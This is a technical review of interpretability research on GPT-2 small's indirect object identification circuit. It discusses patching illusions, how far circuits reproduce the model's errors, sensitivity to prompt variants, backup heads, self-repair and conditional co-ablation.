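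A tiny network built to copy its input *x* has three hidden units with values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit tracks the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal. Patching a run on the input 1 with a run on the input 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third unit would have given the same output, but the patch left that unit unchanged. The output changed because the difference in the first unit between the two runs pushed the second unit to 2, when it is normally zero.

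Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the IOI task. They looked for the position signal in the layer 8 MLP at the final "to", between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. Patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, patching lowered it by only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP raised the logit difference by 8%. They could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch was not evidence that this MLP carries the signal.

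The same method gave a much more believable result in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching one direction there lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's average preference. The drop was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the name movers' queries ignore. The test sentences had different names, objects and templates from those used in training. The S-inhibition heads write along this direction, and it is close to the direction that most affects which name the name movers attend to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions. These results support Wang and colleagues' account of how the position signal travels.

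Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the third unit of the toy network, which everybody agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of that direction that the output ignores left only 20% of the patch's effect, so the check would reject the correct direction too. They also pointed out that the MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. When a direction of this kind does work, they would call it a discovery about the network's latent structure.

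Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components with an effect of that size would change it. They had also admitted that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden units swaps the idle route with the real one. Wu and colleagues' calculation shows that the check isn't reliable on its own. But the case against the layer 8 MLP doesn't depend on that check alone, because patching the whole MLP moved the logit difference in the opposite direction. The remaining dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. An idle route may be useful to someone who wants to control the model, but it doesn't explain how the intact model picks Mary.

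### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

These scores mostly reflect sentences that GPT-2 small gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits also reproduce its errors. On 100,000 IOI sentences, the model scored the wrong name above the right one 884 times. They then ran four circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the correct cases. One was Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the other three were found with ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, which learns a gate for each edge and closes as many as it can. In the faithfulness columns below, an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

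| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, resample ablation | Errors reproduced, mean | Errors reproduced, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

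Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would have matched about half of those errors. The circuit answered the other 84.8% correctly.

The model might make its mistakes when it is nearly undecided, so that any small disturbance changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched its errors with correct answers on which it was equally unsure. The circuit picked the wrong name in 14.8% of the matched cases the model got wrong and 5.1% of those it got right. So the circuit's errors help predict the model's, but only a little.

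Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts of the circuit by adding 63 outputs of particular heads at particular positions, chosen from 3,574 candidates to reproduce more errors. On a new set of sentences, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of errors, and just biasing the circuit towards the subject's name reproduced 20.4%. The gain was smaller under resample ablation, where the share of errors reproduced rose from 40.9% to 60.9%.

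Much of the missing information concerned the object being given. In one sentence, the model chose the wrong name when the gift was a bone. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads had read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, so the object affects the answer partly through heads already in the circuit. Inserting only the changed signal from the S-inhibition heads into the queries of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, made the original circuit reproduce 120 of the 137 errors.

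A smaller group of errors came from the keys. Five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents "Mary", which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve it. Wang and colleagues had not traced the keys. Their circuit is a good account of how the model usually succeeds, but it leaves out influences that decide close cases.

### Which claims hold up

The percentage depends on the replacement value used in ablation. In Zhang and colleagues' test, changing only that value lowers the score of Wang and colleagues' circuit from 0.956 to 0.644. The ranking of circuits also changes. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit is closer to the full model than the ACDC circuit is, but under resample ablation it is further away.

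The exact list of components is doubtful too. Researchers call an explanation identifiable if the evidence singles it out from its rivals, and faithfulness scores do not single out one circuit here. Under mean ablation, all four circuits agree with the model on more than 97% of its correct answers, even though the EAP-IG circuit has about 25 times as many edges as the Edge Pruning circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem whose variance researchers should study. By that standard, a diagram from a single run should give some indication of which edges would reappear with new sentences or a different threshold.

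The roles of the main heads are better supported because the evidence for them comes from several kinds of test. Researchers can read the name movers' ability to copy from their weights, without ablation. Franco and Crovella recovered the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers by decomposing attention scores, and Makelov and colleagues found the signal that passes between them with a method that used no information about either group. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the errors they recovered pass through the same link. I am less confident about the "fuzzy" induction heads and the weaker backup heads, whose place in the circuit depends more on where the researchers set their threshold.

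This dependence on measurement limits how the IOI circuit can be used to check other methods. A new method that misses the name movers or the S-inhibition heads is probably wrong, but if its result differs only on a particular edge, the cause may just be a different ablation.

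## How far the result depends on the choice of prompts

Wang and colleagues found their circuit using fifteen templates, all of which name two people, repeat one of the names and end with an act of giving. Even if the main heads keep their roles under every metric, they might explain only how the model handles sentences of this kind. To find out, researchers have to change the sentences, check whether GPT-2 small still predicts the right name, and then check whether the same components are responsible.

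### How often GPT-2 small gets the name right

Published figures differ even for ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported 79.7% in May 2026. A month later, Yongzhong Xu reported 57% in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* and concluded that GPT-2 small does not solve the task at all.

| | Prompts | Wording | What counts as right | Result |
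|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 | 15 templates, 100 names | IO scores above S | 99.3% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 | 4 templates, 29 names, 8 objects | the first word the model writes is IO | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500 | 1 template, 42 names, 6 objects | IO scores above S | 57% |
| Xu | the same 500 | the same | IO scores above every other token | 13% |

The first two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model generate any text. This difference could easily explain the gap, but that is unproven because none of these researchers scored the same GPT-2 small outputs both ways. Xu applied both measures to OLMoE, a larger open model, which ranked IO above S on 99.6% of prompts but ranked IO first among all tokens on only 58.6%. On most of the remaining prompts, function words or punctuation outscored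 both names.

The result also depends on the wording of the prompts. Without the prompts about "the keys", GPT-2 small's success rate in the audit rises to 92.5%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi drew five random sets of prompts, and their headline figure is the lowest of the five success rates; the highest was 85.7%. The model failed on at least three-quarters of the "keys" prompts in every set, so the effect of the word is well established. They first suspected a sparse autoencoder feature whose automatic label refers to cryptographic keys, because it was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. But when they removed it, the number of right answers on the 45 "keys" prompts went from three to two. In the other four sets, other features predicted failure best, so the cause inside the model is not yet well established.

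The 57% is harder to reconcile with the 99.3%, because both figures measure how often IO scores above S. Xu's template also closely resembles the original ones. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured accuracy on similar sentences at 98.8% when IO came first and 99.6% when S came first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also describes GPT-2 small as nearly perfect by logit difference.

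Xu may have tested a different model. The paper calls it "GPT-2 124M" but doesn't specify the weights. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), uses the same label for a model with GPT-2 small's architecture but trained on FineWeb, a different collection of web text. If the name task used that model too, the 57% isn't a measurement of OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Neither paper confirms this, but it would explain why this result is so far from all the others.

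### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when a sentence repeats both names, but they tested only the full model on such sentences. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the circuit on them. They interpreted the circuit as carrying out three steps: find the names, discard any that repeat, and output the one that remains. They then wrote sentences on which these steps should fail.

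In the first kind, "Mary was happy" comes between the opening clause and "John gave a drink to". Both names now repeat, so the algorithm has no name left to output. The second kind also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice. A mechanism that suppresses the most repeated name should now answer "John". The researchers measured the average logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind:

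| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model still prefers Mary on average, though less strongly each time. The paper states that the model predicts IO over S about 89% of the time when Mary occurs twice, but this figure appears to be the average logit difference converted into a probability, not the share of prompts. That share is lower on similar sentences, at 76.6% based on Wang and colleagues' figures and 68.4% as reported by Rai and colleagues.

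On sentences that should defeat it, the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. When Mary appears three times, its logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in an ordinary sentence. At the second "Mary", the same heads count as outside the circuit, so the ablation removes the information that Mary is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads then receive only the signal that John is repeated, so the circuit favors Mary, the right name.

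The researchers call this "S2 Hacking". It starts with duplicate token head 3.0, which treats the two repeated names about equally in the full model but favours the subject in the isolated circuit. The bias passes through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 to S-inhibition head 8.6, which then gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary" instead of attending to both about equally. The circuit's high score therefore results from isolating the circuit and tells us little about how GPT-2 small handles these sentences.

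Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing routes by adding ten edges to the original circuit, which has 110 by their count. The new edges carry information from the second "Mary" into the duplicate token and previous token heads, and they brought the circuit's logit difference down to 77% of the model's. For prompts with three Marys, adding twenty edges brought it to 79%. Neither change required new heads, and the researchers concluded that the circuit generalises by reusing all 26 of its heads.

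They also report that the old and new circuits share 92% and 85% of their edges, but these figures are less informative than they look. The researchers started from the original circuit and only added to it, so the new circuits, with 120 and 130 edges, necessarily contain all 110 old ones. Their path patching is better evidence because it could have given different results. They measured every head's direct effect on the output again and found no additional name mover worth including. The four known S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects on the name movers' queries.

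But the new edges carry evidence against Mary, so it is still unclear why the model tends to choose her. Nainani and colleagues found that both the model and the extended circuit do better when IO comes first in the sentence. They suspect the cause is previous token head 2.2, which responds mainly to whichever name appears first, but they left a fuller explanation to future work. So far, the heads carry over to new sentences better than the three-step algorithm does.

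### Tracing one sentence at a time

A circuit averaged over many prompts can hide differences between them. Franco and colleagues avoided the averaging with ACC++, their method for tracing a circuit from a single run of the model. It asks why a head attends from one token to another, and works backwards:

1. Split the matrix that compares the head's queries and keys into pairs of directions. Each pair has one direction for the attending token and one for the token it attends to.
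2. Treat each earlier component's output along each direction as a separate candidate signal.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. Remove the highest-ranked candidate, recompute the attention, and repeat until it drops below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.
5. Do the same for the heads that sent those signals.

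The trace begins at the components that directly raise the score of the right answer. In GPT-2 small, an average IOI trace has 85 nodes and 154 edges. The researchers traced prompts in fifteen wordings and both name orders, keeping only prompts the model answered correctly. They measured the difference between two traces as the share of their combined edges that appeared in only one of them, counting the directions as part of each edge. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar traces.

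GPT-2 small's traces fell into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording within either. Wang and colleagues had suspected that each of their templates used a slightly different circuit. By this measure, swapping the names at the start of the sentence makes a bigger difference than changing "While" to "Then". In Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, wording made the bigger difference, and the traces formed many smaller groups that mostly matched it. A researcher who relied on the GPT-2 small result to balance the name orders and ignore the wording would therefore miss the larger source of variation in Pythia.

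In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 is used in both groups but receives different signals in each. When the subject comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which makes 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When IO comes first, it cannot be the second item, and the trace relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues concluded that two different upstream mechanisms use the same head.

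Part of this difference may have a simpler explanation. The signals that reach head 9.9 at "to" point in roughly opposite directions for the two name orders, but a single mechanism that encodes which name to avoid would also produce opposite signals when the order changes. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had already found a single channel that can steer 9.9 away from either name. Such a mechanism doesn't as easily explain why the model marks the indirect object itself differently in the two orders. However, the evidence for that difference depends on descriptions by a language model, which Franco and colleagues regard as only suggestive. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce its signal.

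The researchers repeated the exercise with mGPT, a multilingual model, on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences. The traces again grouped first by name order, then by language within each order. Many of the same components appeared in the traces for every language, but the signals often differed. More closely related languages had more similar traces, though four languages give only six pairs to compare. Results for Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, were similar.

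### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues showed that an averaged circuit can fit a set of sentences well even when the model uses different mechanisms for different sentences. They chose tasks that a model handles in clearly different ways, mixed the prompts half and half, and used a standard algorithm to find a single circuit.

In one case, they combined two-number addition with "entity binding", in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model must say what one box contains. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of the model's edges. Faithfulness is again 1 for the full model and 0 for an empty circuit.

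| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as each of them on its own task. Its edges suggest that the algorithm combined parts of two mechanisms rather than finding one common to both tasks. Of these edges, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Results for GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

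These circuits could easily contain two mechanisms, since Llama-3.1-8B has on the order of a million edges and 5% of them is tens of thousands. A circuit of 26 hand-picked heads has much less room for two. Even so, the experiment shows that high faithfulness on a set of prompts is not evidence that the model processes them all the same way. The original circuit's 87% faithfulness therefore doesn't establish whether the model has one way of finding Mary or two.

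### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues next looked for such differences within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, seven of them for IOI. The IOI variants include both name orders, a third person, an extra sentence about the indirect object, "Person X" in place of a name, and a passive ending, "John was given drink by". For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant that differed in one respect. They counted the circuit as transferring unless it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than their estimate of the noise.

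| Task and model | Both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Entity binding, Llama and Qwen | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence, all three models | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, circuits did not transfer both ways between any pair of IOI variants. Circuits in Llama and Qwen did so in only three of fourteen pairs, even though Llama answered every IOI variant perfectly and Qwen scored at least 97.8%, so the sensitivity to prompts is not limited to small models. GPT-2 small's low accuracy, 68.4% with the extra sentence and 60.8% with three people, might still have contributed to its result by leaving less behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. Not every change to the prompts prevents transfer, since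 circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants.

The 86 one-way results are ambiguous. A circuit for a harder variant may contain everything an easier one needs plus something extra, so only the harder variant's circuit transfers. Alternatively, the two variants may use distinct mechanisms that partly overlap. Rai and colleagues accept both readings as possible. Some losses are large. In Qwen, the entity-binding circuit for the first object in a list of eight scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the last object. Even so, only the seven pairs that failed both ways are strong evidence of different mechanisms, and four of those are IOI pairs.

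The overlap between circuits doesn't help much in telling these cases apart. Rai and colleagues measured it as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. If the two circuits are the same size, they share roughly 70% of their edges at the median when both transfer and 62% when neither does.

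The researchers also tried to find the different mechanisms without knowing which variant each prompt came from. They scored every edge on every prompt, grouped prompts with similar scores and found a circuit for each group. The grouping separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed both ways, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping. The method seems to detect large differences in mechanism and miss smaller ones, though many of the smaller ones may not exist.

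The result also depends on which prompts count as the same task. In "John was given drink by", the right answer is still Mary, but she is now the giver instead of the recipient. A model can answer both versions by naming the person mentioned only once, without identifying an indirect object in either. If a circuit transfers between them, that is evidence for this simpler rule, and the name "indirect object identification" may overstate what the model does.

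### Do shared heads mean one algorithm?

Most of these results are compatible with the view that GPT-2 small uses a single IOI algorithm. On this view, new sentences change the heads' inputs but not their functions. The same name movers copy, the same S-inhibition heads direct them, and extra edges appear only because the sentences contain extra repetitions.

Shared heads are weak evidence that the model treats two prompt variants as the same task, because different tasks can use the same heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that most of the IOI heads in GPT-2 medium also belong to the circuit for a different task, naming the colour of an object. Low overlap between circuits is also weak evidence that the model treats the variants differently. As Rai and colleagues note, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that several circuits with little in common can support one task. Two variants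 could therefore have rather different circuit diagrams even if the model treated them identically.

Finding an internal signal that plays the same role in many kinds of sentence would be more convincing. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a search across 165 natural sentence frames for a "core", a small set of directions in the model's activations that controls the answer. The researchers then tested the core on 27 new frames with 40 new names, and on Wang and colleagues' fifteen templates. Intervening on it inverted the answer in all six models, including GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, intervening on a single direction inverted the answer only partly.

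This is the best support for the reply, since the core came from a much wider range of sentences than the original circuit. The core's size was partly a choice, however, because no natural gap separated its directions from the rest. The researchers set the size according to how much the intervention changed the answer. The result also concerns a signal that determines the answer, whatever computation produced it. A model could compute which name to avoid in several ways and still represent the result along the same few directions.

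That possibility fits the evidence from GPT-2 small fairly well. The late part of the circuit, where S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, still works when names are repeated and in either name order. The early part, which identifies the name to avoid, depends more on the sentence and is less well understood. Predicting the model's answer to a new kind of sentence would require understanding this early part, for example when both names repeat and the three-step algorithm has no name left to output.

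## Backup heads and self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, from GPT-2 small. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, even though these heads do most of the copying of "Mary" into the output. The researchers repeated path patching on the damaged model and found other heads writing the name.

The earlier path patching experiments could not have shown this self-repair, because path patching prevents other heads from responding to the change to the name movers, whereas ablation lets everything downstream recompute. The name movers therefore looked decisive under path patching but almost dispensable under ablation.

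Wang and colleagues used the term "backup name movers" for the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal. These heads do different things in the intact model. Four closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. One attends mostly to the first "John" and copies that, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses, so it copies the second "John". Some of the eight therefore normally favour the wrong name or neither name.

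Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be responding to the removal of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and 10.0 is in a later layer, so the removal changes neither the inputs nor the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. They were presumably listed because they already had some effect, which stood out more once the name movers were gone. The "backup head" category therefore includes heads that do not change their behavior when the name movers are removed.

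Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one part. A model trained this way would benefit from backups. The researchers also doubted that training would produce perfect duplicates. Two heads may look redundant on IOI sentences and still do different jobs on other text.

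### How compensation hides an important head

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference and the rest of the model adds 1.5. Head B adds nothing, but would add 1.8 if A were missing.

| Heads removed | From A | From B | From the rest | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | – |
| A | – | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.0 | – | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| A and B | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

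Head A supplies more than half of the intact score, and removing both A and B lowers the score ten times as much as removing A alone. A researcher who removes only one head at a time will miss this and conclude that A hardly matters and B doesn't matter at all.

Researchers call this recovery self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

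self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the ablated head's direct effect)

Removing A changes its direct effect by −2.0 and the score by −0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8. Rushing and Nanda apply the formula to the logit of the correct next token, but it works equally well for a logit difference.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for GPT-2 small. On its IOI sentences, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. This 11% drop is about twice what Wang and colleagues found on different sentences, but still small. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, which is about four times the net drop in the logit difference. Since their contribution started at 0.57, the backup heads, taken together, were already helping before anything was removed.

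To test whether this response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half the drop expected from the heads' increased contribution. Other components may have partly compensated when the backup heads could not respond.

### Where the compensation comes from

Some of the recovery comes from weaker suppression. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker when it reaches the copy-suppression heads, 10.7 and 11.10, so they subtract less from that token's score. For instance, if a suppressing head's contribution goes from −1.2 to −0.4, the logit difference rises by 0.8 without any other head starting to copy the name.

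McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the self-repair in IOI comes from this effect. For each component *c* after the name movers, they measured its contribution to the logit difference before the removal (*x*) and after it (*y*). The component's share of the self-repair is then

(*y*<sub>*c*</sub> − *x*<sub>*c*</sub>) / Σ (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where the sum runs over all the components being compared. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. The researchers attribute nearly all of this to copy suppression, because they found that in IOI sentences the name movers entirely control what these two heads do.

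Backup heads and copy-suppression heads respond differently to the loss of the name movers. When the name movers predict "Mary", a copy-suppression head attends more to that name and lowers its score. A backup head attends less to it, and raises its score when it does attend. Removing the name movers therefore turns the backup head's attention back towards "Mary". The cause of this shift is less clear. The name movers write the vector that scores "Mary" into the residual stream, where later heads can read it. McDougall and colleagues found that this vector has little effect on self-repair, however, so the backup heads must be using some other signal.

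Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text and measured the effect on the correct next word. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of The Pile. Most heads matter only occasionally, so they limited some measurements to the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes.

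They had expected later heads and MLPs to explain almost all of it. Instead, a sizeable part came from LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model converts it into logits. This step divides by a number σ that is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector. Several components often write in similar directions, so removing one of them tends to shorten the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, σ′, and everything that remains gets larger. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else can respond,

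change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. The same 2% rescaling adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5, so this effect should matter less for IOI scores than for the logit of a single word.

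Rushing and Nanda found that, for one head in Pythia-160M, σ/σ′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers of various models, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication because the fractions for individual tokens can be extreme, and they capped each one between 0 and 100%. In some cases, zeroing a helpful head in the last attention layer raised the correct word's score. Only the rescaling could have caused this, so zero ablation may create some of the self-repair that researchers measure with it.

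MLPs contribute to self-repair in much the same way as copy-suppression heads. For example, a head might add *x* to a word's logit and a later MLP neuron might respond by subtracting 0.7*x*, for a net effect of 0.3*x*. If removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, and the other 0.7*x* counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

A few neurons often accounted for a large share of the self-repair. When researchers ablated a late head in Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible varied with the text. In a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly in opposite directions, so one cannot simply list the repairing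 neurons and correct for them.

Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. The model might compensate almost fully for losing a head on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect was almost useless for predicting what ablation would do. An average of "70% repaired" would therefore be a poor estimate of the repair on any particular sentence.

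### The Hydra effect and the dropout hypothesis

In 2023, Thomas McGrath and others at Google DeepMind found similar behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their paper, *The Hydra Effect*, names the behaviour after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of an entire attention layer or MLP with its output on other prompts, then compared the damage with the layer's direct effect on the word to which the intact model gave the highest probability.

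They expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect implied, because it might also break later computations. For most prompts and layers it did less. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added much more to the answer's score than before, while most other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs that had been lowering the score also lowered it less. Together, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss when they ablated layers in the middle of the network. The balance shifted toward the MLPs with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all the compensation came from them.

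This model was trained without dropout or any related technique that skips whole layers, so *The Hydra Effect* claims to disprove the dropout hypothesis. It does show that a model can develop self-repair without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues likewise found copy suppression in models trained without it. But neither result rules out that dropout gave GPT-2 small more or stronger backups. A direct test would be to train GPT-2 small with and without dropout, keeping everything else the same, and remove the name movers from each version.

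If self-repair doesn't require dropout, it is odd that models have it, since nobody removes their components in normal use. Real inputs do contain damaged text, but *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) treats recovery from that as a separate problem. The DeepMind researchers conjectured that training might occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can cope.

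Rushing and Nanda consider another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer revises the provisional answer it receives. Several heads in different layers can copy a name when the text calls for one. The output of the first head to do so also signals that the name has been copied, and the later heads then do something else. If an experimenter removes the first head, that signal is missing and a later head copies the name.

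The name-moving heads in GPT-2 small fit this account fairly well. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads copying names even when nothing had been removed. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. In GPT-2 medium, they found a head that contributes less when its own output is added to its input, as one would expect if the output included a "done" signal. But the hypothesis doesn't cover everything, since previous token and induction heads do not seem to have replacements, and it is hard to see how a mechanism with several dependent steps, such as the one that runs through the S-inhibition heads, could be repeated from layer to layer.

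Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves "intentionally". They changed their minds about the part of self-repair that comes from LayerNorm, because it follows from the arithmetic of normalisation and the way researchers remove a head. They suspect that other instances of self-repair are also side effects. Self-repair through copy suppression already looks like one, because the suppressing heads do the same thing before and after the removal but have less to suppress afterwards.

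### Finding backup heads with conditional co-ablation

Most methods for finding circuits score each component in the intact model. In the example above, they would all give head B a score of zero, because its contribution is zero, removing it changes nothing, and a small change to its output may have no effect while A is working.

Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen even with complete measurements of each component. Their construction contains a main pathway *q*, which is 1 when present and 0 when removed, a backup with activation *b* and an irrelevant head with activation *n*. The output depends on

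*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

When *q* = 1, the output is 1 whatever *b* is, so the backup and the irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. No score based on these quantities can then distinguish the two heads. Once the main pathway is gone, the output equals *b*, so removing the backup as well destroys the output.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore takes a set of main heads as given and measures every other head twice:

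1. Remove the candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the main heads, then remove the candidate as well and measure how much further the output changes.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

In the earlier example, head B scores 1.8 − 0 = 1.8. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

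The method can be used without specifying that "Mary" is the right answer. It measures a change in output by the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability under the intact model. Raising every logit equally counts as no change, because it leaves the probabilities the same.

Subtracting also captures interactions among more than two heads. With three main heads, a candidate could interact with any one, any two or all three of them, which makes seven possible interactions. Gong and colleagues show that the change in the candidate's effect is exactly the sum of all seven. This method takes two runs for each candidate, far fewer than measuring the interactions separately would take.

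The method had to pick out the eight known backup heads from the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers. Its score was the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What it measures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate (AtP\*) | intact model | 0.665 |
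| Size of each head's effect | name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | the change between the two | 0.941 |
| Change in contribution to "Mary" over "John" | the change between the two | 0.971 |

Comparing the intact and damaged models seems to matter more than how one measures the effect. With an ordinary squared distance in place of the weighted variance, the method still reached an AUC of 0.905. The simplest comparison, in the last row, did best, but it has an advantage because it uses the right answer and closely resembles the way Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads. Since only eight of the 141 heads are backups, a ranking with an AUC of 0.941 can still place many other heads near the top. Its average precision was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model estimate.

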